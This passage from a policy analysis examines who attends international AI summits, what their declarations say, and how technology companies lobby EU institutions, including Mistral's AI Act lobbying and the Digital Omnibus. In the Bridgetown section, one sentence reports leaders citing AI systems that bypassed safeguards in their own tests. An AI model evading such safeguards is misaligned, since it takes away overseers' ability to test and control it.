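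The organisers then added the agenda's only trade unionist, from the CWU. Carolan first reported this as a response to the criticism in July. Carolan's later dispatch suggests that the immediate cause was a committee hearing a few weeks before the summit, where members of the Irish parliament challenged the minister about it. If that is right, public criticism alone achieved little over the summer, and the organisers added the speaker after elected politicians took up the matter.

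The Financial Services Union took a different route, lobbying the government and meeting Smyth. On 13 October, the day before the summit, it announced that it would attend as a delegate. In the union's *FSU will attend the EU AI Conference after securing union participation* (2026), its general secretary, John O'Connell, said, "Unions should not have to lobby Government to receive an invite." After three months of effort, the unions had one shared slot and at least one seat in the audience.

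The CWU's branch for technology workers organised a rival event, the Workers' AI Counter Summit, which took place on 10 and 11 October at the union's Dublin headquarters under the slogan "Workers Against Slopaganda". In *GSG 26-26 Workers’ AI Counter Summit* (2026), the CWU said that it did not oppose technology but wanted to discuss who decides how AI enters a workplace and what part collective bargaining should play. Anyone could propose talks, poetry or film, and the public could register. DATA Ireland's *AI Counter Summit* (2026), the event's web page, lists speakers including Birhane, the technology writer Paris Marx, and a researcher from SOMO, a group that investigates multinational companies.

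The counter-summit was also unbalanced, since almost all of its advertised guests were critics of the industry. However, a union meeting in its own building has no duty to invite its opponents, whereas a government spending public money might be expected to hear more than one side.

The unions' event in Dublin attracted some press attention. The Irish Times' *Employers use AI to monitor staff* (2026) reported claims about workplace surveillance and about plans in some sectors, such as law, to eliminate many entry-level jobs. American public radio also covered the event in Rubin (2026), *In Dublin, tech workers raise concerns about AI*. The unions reached journalists without the government's help, but the European commissioners spoke at a separate event across town a few days later.

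Protesters gathered outside the official summit on 14 October, some of them objecting to the lack of independent or critical voices. Delegates also had to pass a picket line from an unrelated public sector strike, which was closing schools across Ireland the same day.

### Travel, timing and the leaders' room

People invited to a summit can attend only if they can afford the journey and get any visa they need. Amnesty International criticised the Paris organisers for giving no support to human rights advocates and community representatives who needed visas to enter France. It did not say how many people were affected or report that France had refused anyone a visa, so the size of the problem is unknown. But the visa requirement clearly burdened campaigners from some countries more than large companies, which can usually send somebody who already has the right passport. A campaigner from Lagos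 had to apply to a consulate before travelling to Paris, while one from Berlin could take a train.

Cost can also exclude people. The Global Network Initiative and its partner helped 52 civil society leaders reach New Delhi, most of them from Africa, the Middle East, Latin America and Asia. Registration was open, but the two organisations apparently thought these people needed more than that to attend. Fifty-two is a small number for a summit meant to represent the Global South.

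Short notice makes both problems worse. Hosts have tended to settle the next summit late. A week after the Paris meeting, Creative Commons knew that India would be the next host but had no firm date. Hickok and colleagues point out that Switzerland was confirmed as the 2027 host only in New Delhi, and they complain that unclear procedures lead to last-minute efforts to involve outsiders. A company with a government affairs office can work at such short notice, but a charity that has to apply for a travel grant months ahead can't. Geneva should be easier to plan for, since the Swiss have already announced the dates.

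Even people who overcome these obstacles often find that the day they most wanted to attend is closed to them. Before the Bletchley summit, Byline Times reported that the second day would bring the prime minister together with "a small group of governments, companies and experts", and expected civil society to be missing. The AI Now Institute's participation suggests that this forecast was too pessimistic, but the official wording did name companies and not campaigners. In Paris, if DFRLab is right, the governments met without any outsiders, including companies. New Delhi is the clearest case of a host admitting companies and turning away civil society.

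The G7 summit in France in June 2026 consisted almost entirely of meetings among leaders. The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, is separate from the AI summit series, but it held a working lunch on AI on the last day. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and six smaller companies were due to attend, according to *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The theme was the "safe, rapid and effective deployment" of AI. Brazil, India, Kenya and South Korea were among the guest countries invited to some of the week's discussions.

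The story names no campaigner, trade unionist or academic, but it is a preview written that morning and doesn't prove that none attended. Nor does the G7 advertise itself as a multistakeholder meeting. In choosing companies, the hosts did consider balance between countries. Besides the three leading laboratories, they included one smaller firm from each member country except the United States: Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Black Forest Labs from Germany, Domyn from Italy, Sakana AI from Japan and Synthesia from Britain. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, said openly that the company wanted to use the meeting to extend its partnerships on "sovereign AI" from Canada and Germany to the whole of the G7.

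## Whether attendance shapes agendas and declarations

A place on a panel or at a working lunch usually comes too late to shape an AI summit's agenda or declaration, because the host has already chosen the themes and governments have usually drafted the text. Companies and campaigners can influence both, but mostly in the months beforehand, when nobody counts who takes part.

### From the guest list to the final text

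The mix of participants could affect a summit's results through the invitations, the choice of sessions, the wording of the themes, private meetings, press announcements and the final declaration. Only the host decides whom to invite, though outsiders can ask for an invitation, as the unions in Dublin did.

Outsiders have the most freedom over sessions, because they can propose and run their own. Companies and business associations organised about a third of the sessions in New Delhi. But running a session does not in itself bring its content to the leaders. In *Paris AI Summit summary*, a set of slides from Victoria University of Wellington, Knott asked how anything from the side events was supposed to reach the leaders' agreements. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had coordinated the first International AI Safety Report, which came out a week before the Paris summit, and CSIS described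 him as "omnipresent" at the side events. The leaders still played down safety in their speeches.

The host also picks the event's themes and its name, which has changed from "safety" to "action" to "impact". Outsiders can influence these choices, since officials take advice while they are still deciding. A theme can also work against the host's intentions. Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026*, a paper for the AI Now Institute, that Bletchley's focus on existential risk provoked a heated debate about the harm AI was already doing.

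Companies have a clear advantage in private meetings. Deshmukh and colleagues wrote that hosts had consistently kept the second day for closed talks between governments and industry, with hardly any civil society groups present. "Consistently" may be too strong, because DFRLab described governments in Paris meeting without any outsiders. Even when companies do attend, a president they persuade on the last day has little time to reopen a text that dozens of governments have negotiated, so such a meeting seems more likely to affect national policy or an investment deal than the declaration.

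Governments and companies both save announcements for the summit because the press is there. In Paris, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced €50 billion for AI, on top of €150 billion that a group of companies and investors had pledged. CSIS noted that none of the companies presented the safety frameworks there that they had promised at Seoul. They showed off new products instead. These announcements don't change the declaration, but they affect what people remember. Deshmukh and colleagues complained that news coverage of Paris left an impression of Macron "chest-thumping" about French AI companies, although public-interest AI was one of the summit's formal themes.

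Only governments can agree the declaration. The newsletter Transformer leaked the text the week before the Paris summit, as it recalled in *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, so a version existed before most of the guests had arrived. If companies shaped the Paris statement, they must have done so mostly before the summit, through the preparatory groups or friendly governments. The speaking slots on 10 February are at best indirect evidence of that influence.

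Unlike summit declarations, the voluntary commitments made at Seoul required the companies' agreement. They applied only to companies that signed them, and each company could refuse any wording it disliked, so industry's influence on the text needs no separate proof.

### What governments and companies signed

The Bletchley Declaration is mostly about the dangers of AI. Its signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They also resolved to maintain "an inclusive global dialogue" and continue research on frontier AI safety, according to The National (2023). The declaration lists human rights among many matters for governments to address, along with fairness, privacy and accountability. It does not address market concentration and sets no binding rules.

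At Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set risk limits for their models and not to deploy any system whose risks they couldn't keep under those limits, according to The Star's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024). They also promised to test their models by attacking them ("red-teaming") and to protect trained model files from theft. In the separate Seoul AI Business Pledge, technology companies including Samsung and IBM promised to develop AI responsibly.

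The promise not to deploy an unsafe system, probably the firmest in the series, came from companies. But the companies set their own limits, and no regulator enforces them. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), a civil society tracker found after the February 2025 deadline that six of the sixteen companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. CSIS was more generous and wrote that "many" signatories had complied. Deshmukh and colleagues argued that voluntary schemes create an illusion of progress. They also thought the commitments covered a narrow range of future risks and offered much less on labour, competition or children's safety.

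Almost everyone noticed the change of subject at Paris. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) described governments "doubling down on competition and economic growth", and *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, called the result "boosterism". CSIS judged that the concept of AI safety had apparently disappeared from the official documents. This is a slight overstatement, because in the copy of the declaration from the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on safety and note the companies' voluntary commitments. But the risk they single out is to the integrity of information, not a catastrophic one. According to Transformer, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called the failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented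 magnitude".

The Paris statement contains several things that rights groups had wanted. Its signatories called for AI to be "human rights based", for sustainable AI and for innovation without market concentration. techUK's *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?* mentions this last aim, although techUK is a trade body for technology companies. The wording on concentration is vague, and no government promised any break-ups or investigations. Still, it is odd that the aim appears in the statement from the summit that critics describe as the most corporate, and not in the Bletchley Declaration.

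In New Delhi, governments wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure trustworthy robust AI* (2026). They recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of policy frameworks "that enable innovation", and they called for retraining workers and for energy-efficient AI. A company wary of regulation would prefer this declaration's wording to that of the other two. A month earlier, Deshmukh and colleagues had warned that the summit's track on "democratising" AI could either challenge the few companies that hold most of the computing power or simply mean "more compute, and everyone gets an LLM".

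### What the public asked for before Paris

Before the Paris summit, five French and international organisations ran two consultations with the French presidency, one for the public and one for experts. The organisations were the civic technology company Make.org, the think tank The Future Society, the French Digital Council, and institutes at Sciences Po and the École normale supérieure. The insurer AXA, the consultancy Capgemini Invent and an organisation called Fathom supported the public consultation, according to Make.org's *Consultations ahead of the AI Summit*.

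The public consultation was online and ran from 16 September to 4 November 2024. Make.org's report, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024), takes its title from the question that participants answered. There were 11,661 participants, who submitted 575 proposals and cast 121,325 votes, or about ten votes each. Organisers accepted 502 of the proposals. People could vote for a proposal, vote against it or stay neutral, and analysts then sorted the proposals by these rules:

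- consensus: more than 60% of votes in favour
- controversy: fewer than 60% in favour and more than 15% against
- rejected: more than 60% against
- low priority: more than 40% neutral

The analysts also excluded borderline cases, counting a proposal towards a popular idea only if it had over 63% support. They grouped similar proposals into 15 popular ideas and nine controversial ones. The popular ideas included keeping AI under human control and monitoring its spread (34 proposals), limiting it to certain uses (27), and harmonising ethics and governance worldwide (20). The controversial ideas included a complete ban on AI.

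Anyone could take part, so the participants were people who cared enough about AI to visit the site. The percentages therefore don't measure public opinion as a poll would. But companies did not choose the answers, even though some helped pay for the exercise.

The Future Society ran the expert part and consulted more than 200 people from academia, non-profits, unions and scientific organisations, according to The Future Society's *Citizens and Experts Unite*. That description does not mention companies. The combined results are therefore a fairly good record of what outsiders other than industry wanted from the summit. The organisers presented them on 9 December 2024, two months before it opened. Here they are next to the nearest measures that CSIS found in the final statement:

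| Priority | What participants asked for | Nearest measure in the Paris statement |
|---|---|---|
| Global governance | A scientific panel on AI risks, and ways in for civil society and the Global South | A general aim of more international cooperation |
| Shared standards | A report card on companies' commitments, and clear thresholds for oversight | None |
| Education and work | A global education initiative, and a task force on disruption to jobs | A network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs |
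| Environment | A public ranking of models by sustainability, and mandatory efficiency standards | More work on environmental impact, without substantial commitments |
| Public-interest AI | A shared "AI commons" and a global charter | A public-interest AI platform and incubator |

By this rough scoring, participants got something close to what they wanted on jobs and public-interest AI, something vague on governance and the environment, and nothing on standards. Governments were willing to study a problem or back a new project, but they did not agree to grade companies or set mandatory standards for them.

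Industry influence would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary diplomacy, because a text that sixty governments have to accept rarely contains mandatory standards. It's also unclear how much of the consultation reached the people who wrote the text. The Paraguayan digital rights group TEDIC, in *AI Action Summit*, reported criticism that the drafters had not consulted civil society or academics beforehand. The criticism could be accurate even if the consultation was large, because the organisers had asked people about their priorities, not about a draft.

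### Testing the claim against the summits

Critics have blamed industry for the agendas at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris. Bletchley focused on safety, and civil society made up about 15% of the listed organisations. Campaigners complained that it was a closed shop dominated by big technology companies. Amba Kak, who attended, warned of "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors", according to the AI Now Institute. After Seoul, experts and campaigners worried about corporate domination of AI safety work, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review*. Paris had more campaigners but focused much less on safety, and some people who spoke to Computer Weekly there were worried by political and industry figures' push towards deregulation.

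A safety agenda and a retreat from safety can both be evidence of corporate influence only if there is an explanation for why companies wanted each. In 2023, talk of distant catastrophe may have suited the leading companies because it drew attention away from present harms and towards rules that only rich firms could afford to follow. By 2025, the same companies may have preferred no new rules at all. This explanation is coherent, but critics who apply it only after seeing each agenda haven't predicted anything.

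The claim that industry got its way in Paris also treats industry as one actor, when one of the most prominent AI companies was apparently dissatisfied. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity", according to CSIS. Access Now used the same phrase, but the rights group's complaints were quite different and included wanting more on human rights.

The critics' case would be weaker if a summit attended by many executives produced a declaration that included a demand those executives had opposed in writing. The Paris wording on market concentration is a poor example, since it requires nothing of the largest companies. Their case would also be weaker if a summit with few companies still produced a soft, voluntary text. The best evidence for the critics would be wording from a company's written proposal that appears in a later draft but not in an earlier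 one. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of proposals and drafts for any of the summits.

Paris doesn't give the critics' opponents much evidence either. The civil-society participants wanted different things, so the summit doesn't clearly show that campaigners came in larger numbers and lost. Knott's list of those involved includes Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, and people from the Mozilla Foundation and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which work mostly on other subjects. The Future of Life Institute was so unhappy with the declaration that it urged countries not to sign. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, Müller and Spielkamp, who run the European rights group AlgorithmWatch, were more positive on one point. They thought the debate about AI's sustainability had reached international politics and was "there to stay". Many of the groups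 missing from Bletchley had asked for attention to rights, work and the environment, so an agenda with more on those subjects and less on catastrophe may have been a partial success for them.

### Rival explanations

The host's economic policy explains the changes better than attendance does. Chief executives of technology companies attended throughout the series, so their presence can't explain much of why the agenda changed each time a new government took over as host. Sunak wanted a first international statement on extreme risks and got one. Macron wanted investment, and RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* called Paris "a successful fundraiser" as well as a stage for a French "third way" between America and China. India wanted to lead the Global South while depending on large American companies for infrastructure, according to Deshmukh and colleagues. In national AI guidelines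 published before the summit, India had asked regulators to "avoid compliance-heavy regimes", so the mild language of the New Delhi Declaration matched existing Indian policy.

Companies may still have influenced the summits by helping to write national policies. A government that has spent two years listening to its AI start-ups knows what they want even if they don't attend. Evidence of that influence would be in ministries and lobbying records rather than in a list of summit speakers.

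The change of administration in Washington came too late to explain the Paris agenda. Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, three weeks before the summit, whereas the French contact groups had been meeting since the summer of 2024. CSIS wrote that the new administration agreed with shifts that Macron had already proposed. The new administration did affect the summit's tone. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance objected to foreign governments "tightening the screws on US tech companies" and declared that America "cannot and will not accept that", according to Computer Weekly. Vance argued strongly for the companies' interests, but a count of speakers would record him as a politician, which is a serious weakness in using attendance to measure industry's influence.

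Competition with China may have encouraged governments to talk about winning a race, and Vance used the same speech to criticise cooperation with Beijing. But the rivalry was already intense in 2023, when the United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and China also signed in Paris. The rivalry has since become more organised. In 2026, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI, and 29 countries signed an agreement to set up a Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Those agreements came too late to affect the Paris summit, but they may well affect the Geneva summit in 2027.

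The American and British refusals to sign are more useful as evidence of who did not control the text than as a sign that the summit failed. The United States reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Britain's complaint was almost the opposite. A spokesperson told the Financial Times that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did too little on the harder questions of national security. If American companies had steered the drafting through their own government, that government would presumably have signed the result. The drafters may have softened the text to win Washington over, but if so, they misjudged badly. According to Wildeford's *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but not the Paris statement.

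Public First, a British consultancy, argued in *The trends that shaped the Paris AI Action Summit* that wider forces had been at work almost since Bletchley. That is hard to dispute, but with only four summits, those forces are hard to separate from one another.

### Geneva and Bridgetown

Two UN meetings in 2026 offer a comparison with the summits because no single national government decided everything. Some European officials told CSIS that, after Paris, they were considering asking for an end to the summits and a return to existing multilateral work, much of it at the UN.

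The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. More than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 outside organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The co-chair of one session, on making national rules compatible, told participants that "the world does not need more AI principles." According to a United Nations transcript, governments, international organisations, industry, academics and civil society all took part in that session.

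The summit's main result was a co-chairs' summary of the discussions, not a treaty. Its recurring themes were the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't, the skills and infrastructure needed to close it, human rights, children, and international cooperation. 5Rights' *Leaders recommit to protecting children’s rights at first UN AI Summit* reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, also announced an AI Child Safety Pledge and called for independent testing before AI systems reach children.

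The consultations before Geneva produced the most useful evidence on attendance. According to Brookings, governments ranked capacity-building first, while nearly every other group ranked safety first, so the divide was not between companies and campaigners. Brookings discloses that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are among its donors, but this finding doesn't obviously favour them. The published themes look closer to the governments' preference, although they aren't ranked.

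The choice of countries may therefore matter more than the choice of companies or campaigners. The 28 countries at Bletchley, many of which had advanced AI industries, discussed the most advanced models. In Geneva, 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in any discussion on AI, according to Guterres, quoted in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). A government without computing power or trained regulators has good reasons to prioritize getting them. In this sense, attendance by states does seem to shape agendas, but critics of the AI summits have mostly counted companies and campaigners.

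Companies are also closely involved when the UN takes part. In the same week, also in Geneva, a new AI for Good Global Commission of about 44 members held its first meeting. It includes heads of state, UN agency chiefs and executives from companies including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. Its stated priority is the 2.2 billion people who still lack internet access, who are also potential customers. According to Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026), 180 people, including campaigners, met separately on 8 July, the day after the dialogue ended, to discuss how to get human rights into the UN process. Their meeting came too late to affect that year's discussions, and the UN's mandate provides for only one more dialogue.

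The UN and the Barbadian government co-hosted the second meeting, the Special Summit on AI Safety, in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November. More than 250 people from governments, technology companies, AI safety bodies, universities and civil society attended, according to Tan (2026), in *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, a Chinese-language report for the news agency Xinhua. The report does not break this figure down by group. Brad Smith of Microsoft told the summit by video message that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety" but that its spread in the Global South needed to speed up.

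World events explain safety's return to the centre of the Bridgetown summit more easily than the guest list does. At the UN General Assembly that September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). In the same month, the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister called for control of the most advanced models, citing AI systems that had bypassed the safeguards in their own tests, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reported that a Finnish minister later said the Bridgetown summit had heeded this call.

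The toughest proposals in Bridgetown came from politicians. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted countries to buy a company's models only if they had the right to switch them off in an emergency. Macron, whose own summit had played down safety 21 months earlier, argued that companies should have to accept the safety principles of a new Paris Call before entering a market. Eighteen heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral were among the signatories and promised shutdown mechanisms, but the French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacked means of enforcement, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

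The summit's formal results were milder, and none are binding. The Bridgetown Call to Action urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also backed an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control and suggested that countries share regional pools of AI chips.

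Both UN meetings therefore ended with voluntary results, although neither relied on a single host with an AI industry to promote. This weakens the argument that corporate guests caused the soft language at the AI summits, but doesn't refute it, because companies also attended both UN meetings and there has been no AI summit without them to compare. Governments' own reluctance is at least as likely a cause. In an earlier UN debate about the dialogue, the United States was the only country to push back, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

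Guterres went further than the Call to Action and asked member states to develop a shared framework for managing AI risks within a year, with common testing, basic transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models. His term ends in December 2026, so his successor will be responsible for getting governments to negotiate the framework.

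## Lobbying registers and company meetings around the summits

If companies influence the AI summits through governments, lobbying registers are the obvious place to look for evidence. The EU's records show extensive contact between technology companies and officials over AI rules, but very little about the summits. EU lobbying rules don't cover presidents and prime ministers, and national rules also have gaps.

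### What goes on the record

The European Commission, Parliament and Council jointly run the Transparency Register, a list of organisations that try to influence EU decisions. Companies and trade associations declare their yearly lobbying budgets in bands, such as €100,000 to €199,999. Registration is voluntary, and nobody can fine a company for a false entry, according to *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) by the German group LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels organisation that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The two groups complained about suspicious entries in 2025, which led to almost €48 million in corrections. About €45 million of that came from removing or reducing budgets that were too high, although the groups warn mostly about companies that understate their spending.

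The register doesn't show who met whom, but the Commission publishes lists of meetings. Since 2025, these have included meetings held by management-level staff, according to Kergueno's *New data, more corporate access?* (2025). Euronews (2026) reported that lower-level staff still don't have to disclose theirs. Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) have had to publish all their lobby meetings since November 2023, according to Transparency International EU's *Green Deal imbalance unveiled*. Before that, only MEPs with particular roles in drafting laws had to do so.

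Britain's 2014 lobbying law requires only consultants who lobby for paying clients to register, so it leaves out a company's own executives. Government departments separately publish ministers' meetings with outsiders. Ireland's much broader 2015 law requires companies above a small size to report every four months which officials they lobbied, on what subject and what result they sought. France's 2016 law, known as Sapin II, covers contacts with ministers and the president's staff, but its list of officials left out the president. Under the 2017 decree implementing it, a contact counted only if the lobbyist had started it.

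Suppose the head of an AI company discusses EU rules with the French president at a summit dinner. The EU register would show at most the company's total lobbying budget, and the Commission would have no meeting to publish. The French rules described above would not have required a declaration either, because the president was not on the list and the invitation came from the Élysée Palace. Even a conversation with a European commissioner at the same dinner could have gone unrecorded, because the Commission's 2014 decision on publishing meetings exempted spontaneous encounters.

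### The 86% and the 78%

The most quoted figure on AI lobbying comes from 2023, when the EU was negotiating its AI Act, which sets stricter duties for riskier uses of AI. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials had held that year: 84 with industry and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Industry's share was 86.6%, which the group gave as 86% in a December statement, *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act*.

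In March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) put the share for 2023 at 78%. It did not give the number of meetings or mention the earlier figure. A Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) press release from the same week misworded the claim, so it reads as if 78% of senior officials had met industry.

The most likely explanation is that the first figure covers only part of the year. *Byte by byte* came out in November, and its data on the Parliament stopped at 12 October. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* gives the 86% for "this year" just after a figure for the Parliament "so far this year". If the Commission published 30 more meetings for 2023, half of them with industry, the share would fall to 99 ÷ 127, or 78%. That would be a lot of meetings for the end of a year, but the negotiations were also nearing their end. A change in classification could also explain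 the drop, since moving eight of the original 97 meetings out of the industry category would have the same effect. Without a count behind the 78%, nobody outside the group can tell which happened. The earlier figure is the better one to quote, if it is given with its base and the words "up to autumn 2023".

The greater number of companies in Brussels doesn't fully explain the large imbalance in both figures. LobbyControl counts more than 8,250 companies and trade associations and fewer than 4,750 NGOs on the 2026 register, a ratio of somewhat under two to one, but the ratio in the 97 meetings was seven to one. The imbalance was smaller in the Parliament, where industry had 185 of the 277 meetings on AI that MEPs recorded in 2023, or 67%, although many MEPs did not yet have to record their meetings.

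Meeting lists also show little about what anyone asked for. Corporate Europe Observatory learned more from company papers it obtained from the Swedish government under freedom of information rules. Microsoft, for instance, wanted to remove references to independent experts from the requirements for the largest models. Meta sent member states a 134-page table in the format the negotiators used, but with a column headed "Meta's suggestion" in place of the one for the draft agreement.

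### Spending since 2023

Three recent totals for technology lobbying in the EU look inconsistent but cover different groups:

- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million in 2025, according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*.
- The 23 biggest spenders in the sector, each declaring at least €1 million, were spending €73 million a year according to their register entries on 11 May 2026, LobbyControl found.
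- All 733 registered digital industry groups were spending €151 million a year in October 2025, up from €113 million two years earlier, according to TechCentral.ie's *American tech giants strengthen their influence in Brussels* (2025).

The sector's spending has risen by about a third in two years, not adjusted for inflation. Newcomers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral account for part of the increase, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*. But these budgets cover everything the companies lobby on, including online advertising and app stores, so they don't show how much a company spent on AI rules, let alone on a summit.

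The newer meeting counts are also broader than the one for 2023. In the first half of 2025, large technology companies had 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with MEPs, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. SOMO reports that AI was the most common subject of the Commission meetings. The period includes the Paris summit, but the totals don't show which meetings took place there or dealt with it. Across all subjects and industries, companies and business associations had 69% of the meetings with commissioners' personal staff in 2025 and NGOs had 16%, according to LobbyControl, which cites the news service Table.Media. The NGOs' share was 22% under the previous Commission.

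### Mistral and Cédric O

Mistral had influence with the French government well before the Paris summit. In 2023, the European Parliament wanted the AI Act to impose duties on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Mistral, a French start-up that was only a few months old, opposed this. That summer it opened a Brussels lobbying office and put Cédric O in charge of EU relations. O had been France's secretary of state for digital affairs until the previous year, and in that job had called for more regulation. He now wrote that the rules would in effect prohibit European language models, and helped start an open letter against them that 150 European companies signed. In September, the French government set up a committee on generative AI whose members included O and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, as well as people from Google and Meta.

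France's ethics authority had barred O from lobbying former government colleagues and from owning shares in technology companies, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. The group also says that O's shares in Mistral reportedly earned €23 million and that French senators criticised the conflict of interest. It doesn't report any finding that O broke the restrictions.

Mistral and another start-up, Dust, also had dinner with President Macron at the Élysée. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote on Twitter afterwards that he had said something one week and seen the head of state make an announcement based on it the next. This is unusually direct testimony that a private conversation changed what a government said, but a founder has reasons to sound influential, and the quoted post doesn't identify the announcement. Polu chose to post his account; no register required him to disclose it.

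France, Germany and Italy then resisted binding rules for general-purpose models. The final deal in December 2023 dropped most of the duties the Parliament had proposed but kept transparency rules, with stricter requirements for models trained with the most computing power. Mensch called the result "perfectly manageable".

Both governments said they were protecting a young European industry. France called the proposed duties too strict. Robert Habeck, then Germany's economy minister, said Europe's future competitiveness depended on whether it could develop its own AI. Germany also had a start-up to protect. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. A government that wants a national AI champion will probably oppose rules the champion dislikes, so Macron might have taken the same position without the dinner. The argument about European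 independence looked weaker in February 2024, when Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. The two companies had been negotiating it while Mistral was lobbying on the AI Act, according to MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*.

A French parliamentary inquiry has since questioned both men in public. Mensch appeared on 12 May 2026, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026). According to the Assemblée nationale transcript of O's hearing, the rapporteur said that the AI summit had mobilised hundreds of billions of euros for data centres, and asked whether O still worried about EU subsidies for centres that Europeans don't own. Witnesses at such inquiries testify under oath, so an inquiry is a better way than any register to find out what an executive told the president at a summit.

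### From the Paris summit to the Digital Omnibus

The €150 billion that companies and investors pledged in Paris came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition of more than 60 European companies led by the venture capital firm General Catalyst. They planned to invest the money over five years and called for simpler AI rules that would keep safeguards in place, according to *4 Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit* (Jackson, 2025). During the summit, Ursula von der Leyen posted that "Europe is open for AI and for business!" Nine months later, the Commission she leads proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the AI Act and to the EU's privacy and data laws.

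That order of events suggests that the companies got what they asked for in Paris. A longer timeline makes the connection less clear:

- September 2024: Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, criticises the AI Act and data protection rules in a report on competitiveness for the Commission. Less than two weeks later, Meta organises an open letter called "EU needs AI".
- January 2025: Donald Trump takes office, and American companies start to enlist the new administration against EU digital rules.
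- February 2025: The Champions Initiative makes its pledge and its request in Paris.
- November 2025: The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus.
- Late April 2026: Mensch and the heads of other large companies, in a new group called the European Tech Creators, meet von der Leyen.
- 7 May 2026: EU negotiators provisionally agree on the AI part of the omnibus. It delays the rules for high-risk systems by 16 months and gives companies with up to 750 employees a simpler way to comply.

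The Champions Initiative can't have started the push for simpler rules, because Draghi's report came five months earlier, but industry may still have influenced it. According to SOMO, Draghi heard from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other technology companies while writing the report, but from only one consumer organisation. The Commission later held five omnibus workshops, which it called "reality checks". Of the 138 attendees, 114 were companies and nine were civil society organisations.

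The April meeting is even weaker evidence, although the deal followed within about a week. The Commission had proposed the delay five months earlier, and Germany had been pushing independently for lighter rules, as The Next Web's *Europe’s biggest tech CEOs have formed a standing lobby group* points out.

The texts offer better evidence than the dates. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) compares the Commission's proposals with company lobbying papers. Under the AI Act, a company must enter a system that falls into a listed category in a public database, even if the company decides the system is not high-risk. DigitalEurope, a trade association, asked the EU to abolish mandatory registration, and the Commission proposed deleting that duty. Google asked for wider permission to use sensitive personal data to detect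 bias in AI systems, and the Commission proposed that too. Other matches are looser. Google wanted an exemption from people's right to see their own data when requests take disproportionate effort, while the Commission's text targets people who abuse the right. The two groups attribute the weaker rules on automated decisions mainly to insurers.

A match between a lobbying paper and an official text doesn't show who copied whom. In October 2023, several days before the negotiators' new approach to large models became public, Microsoft sent governments a paper that fitted it. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that Microsoft had inside knowledge, in which case the company was following the officials' text. The comparison of the omnibus with lobbying papers also concentrates on requests that resemble the proposals, so it doesn't show what share of all requests succeeded.

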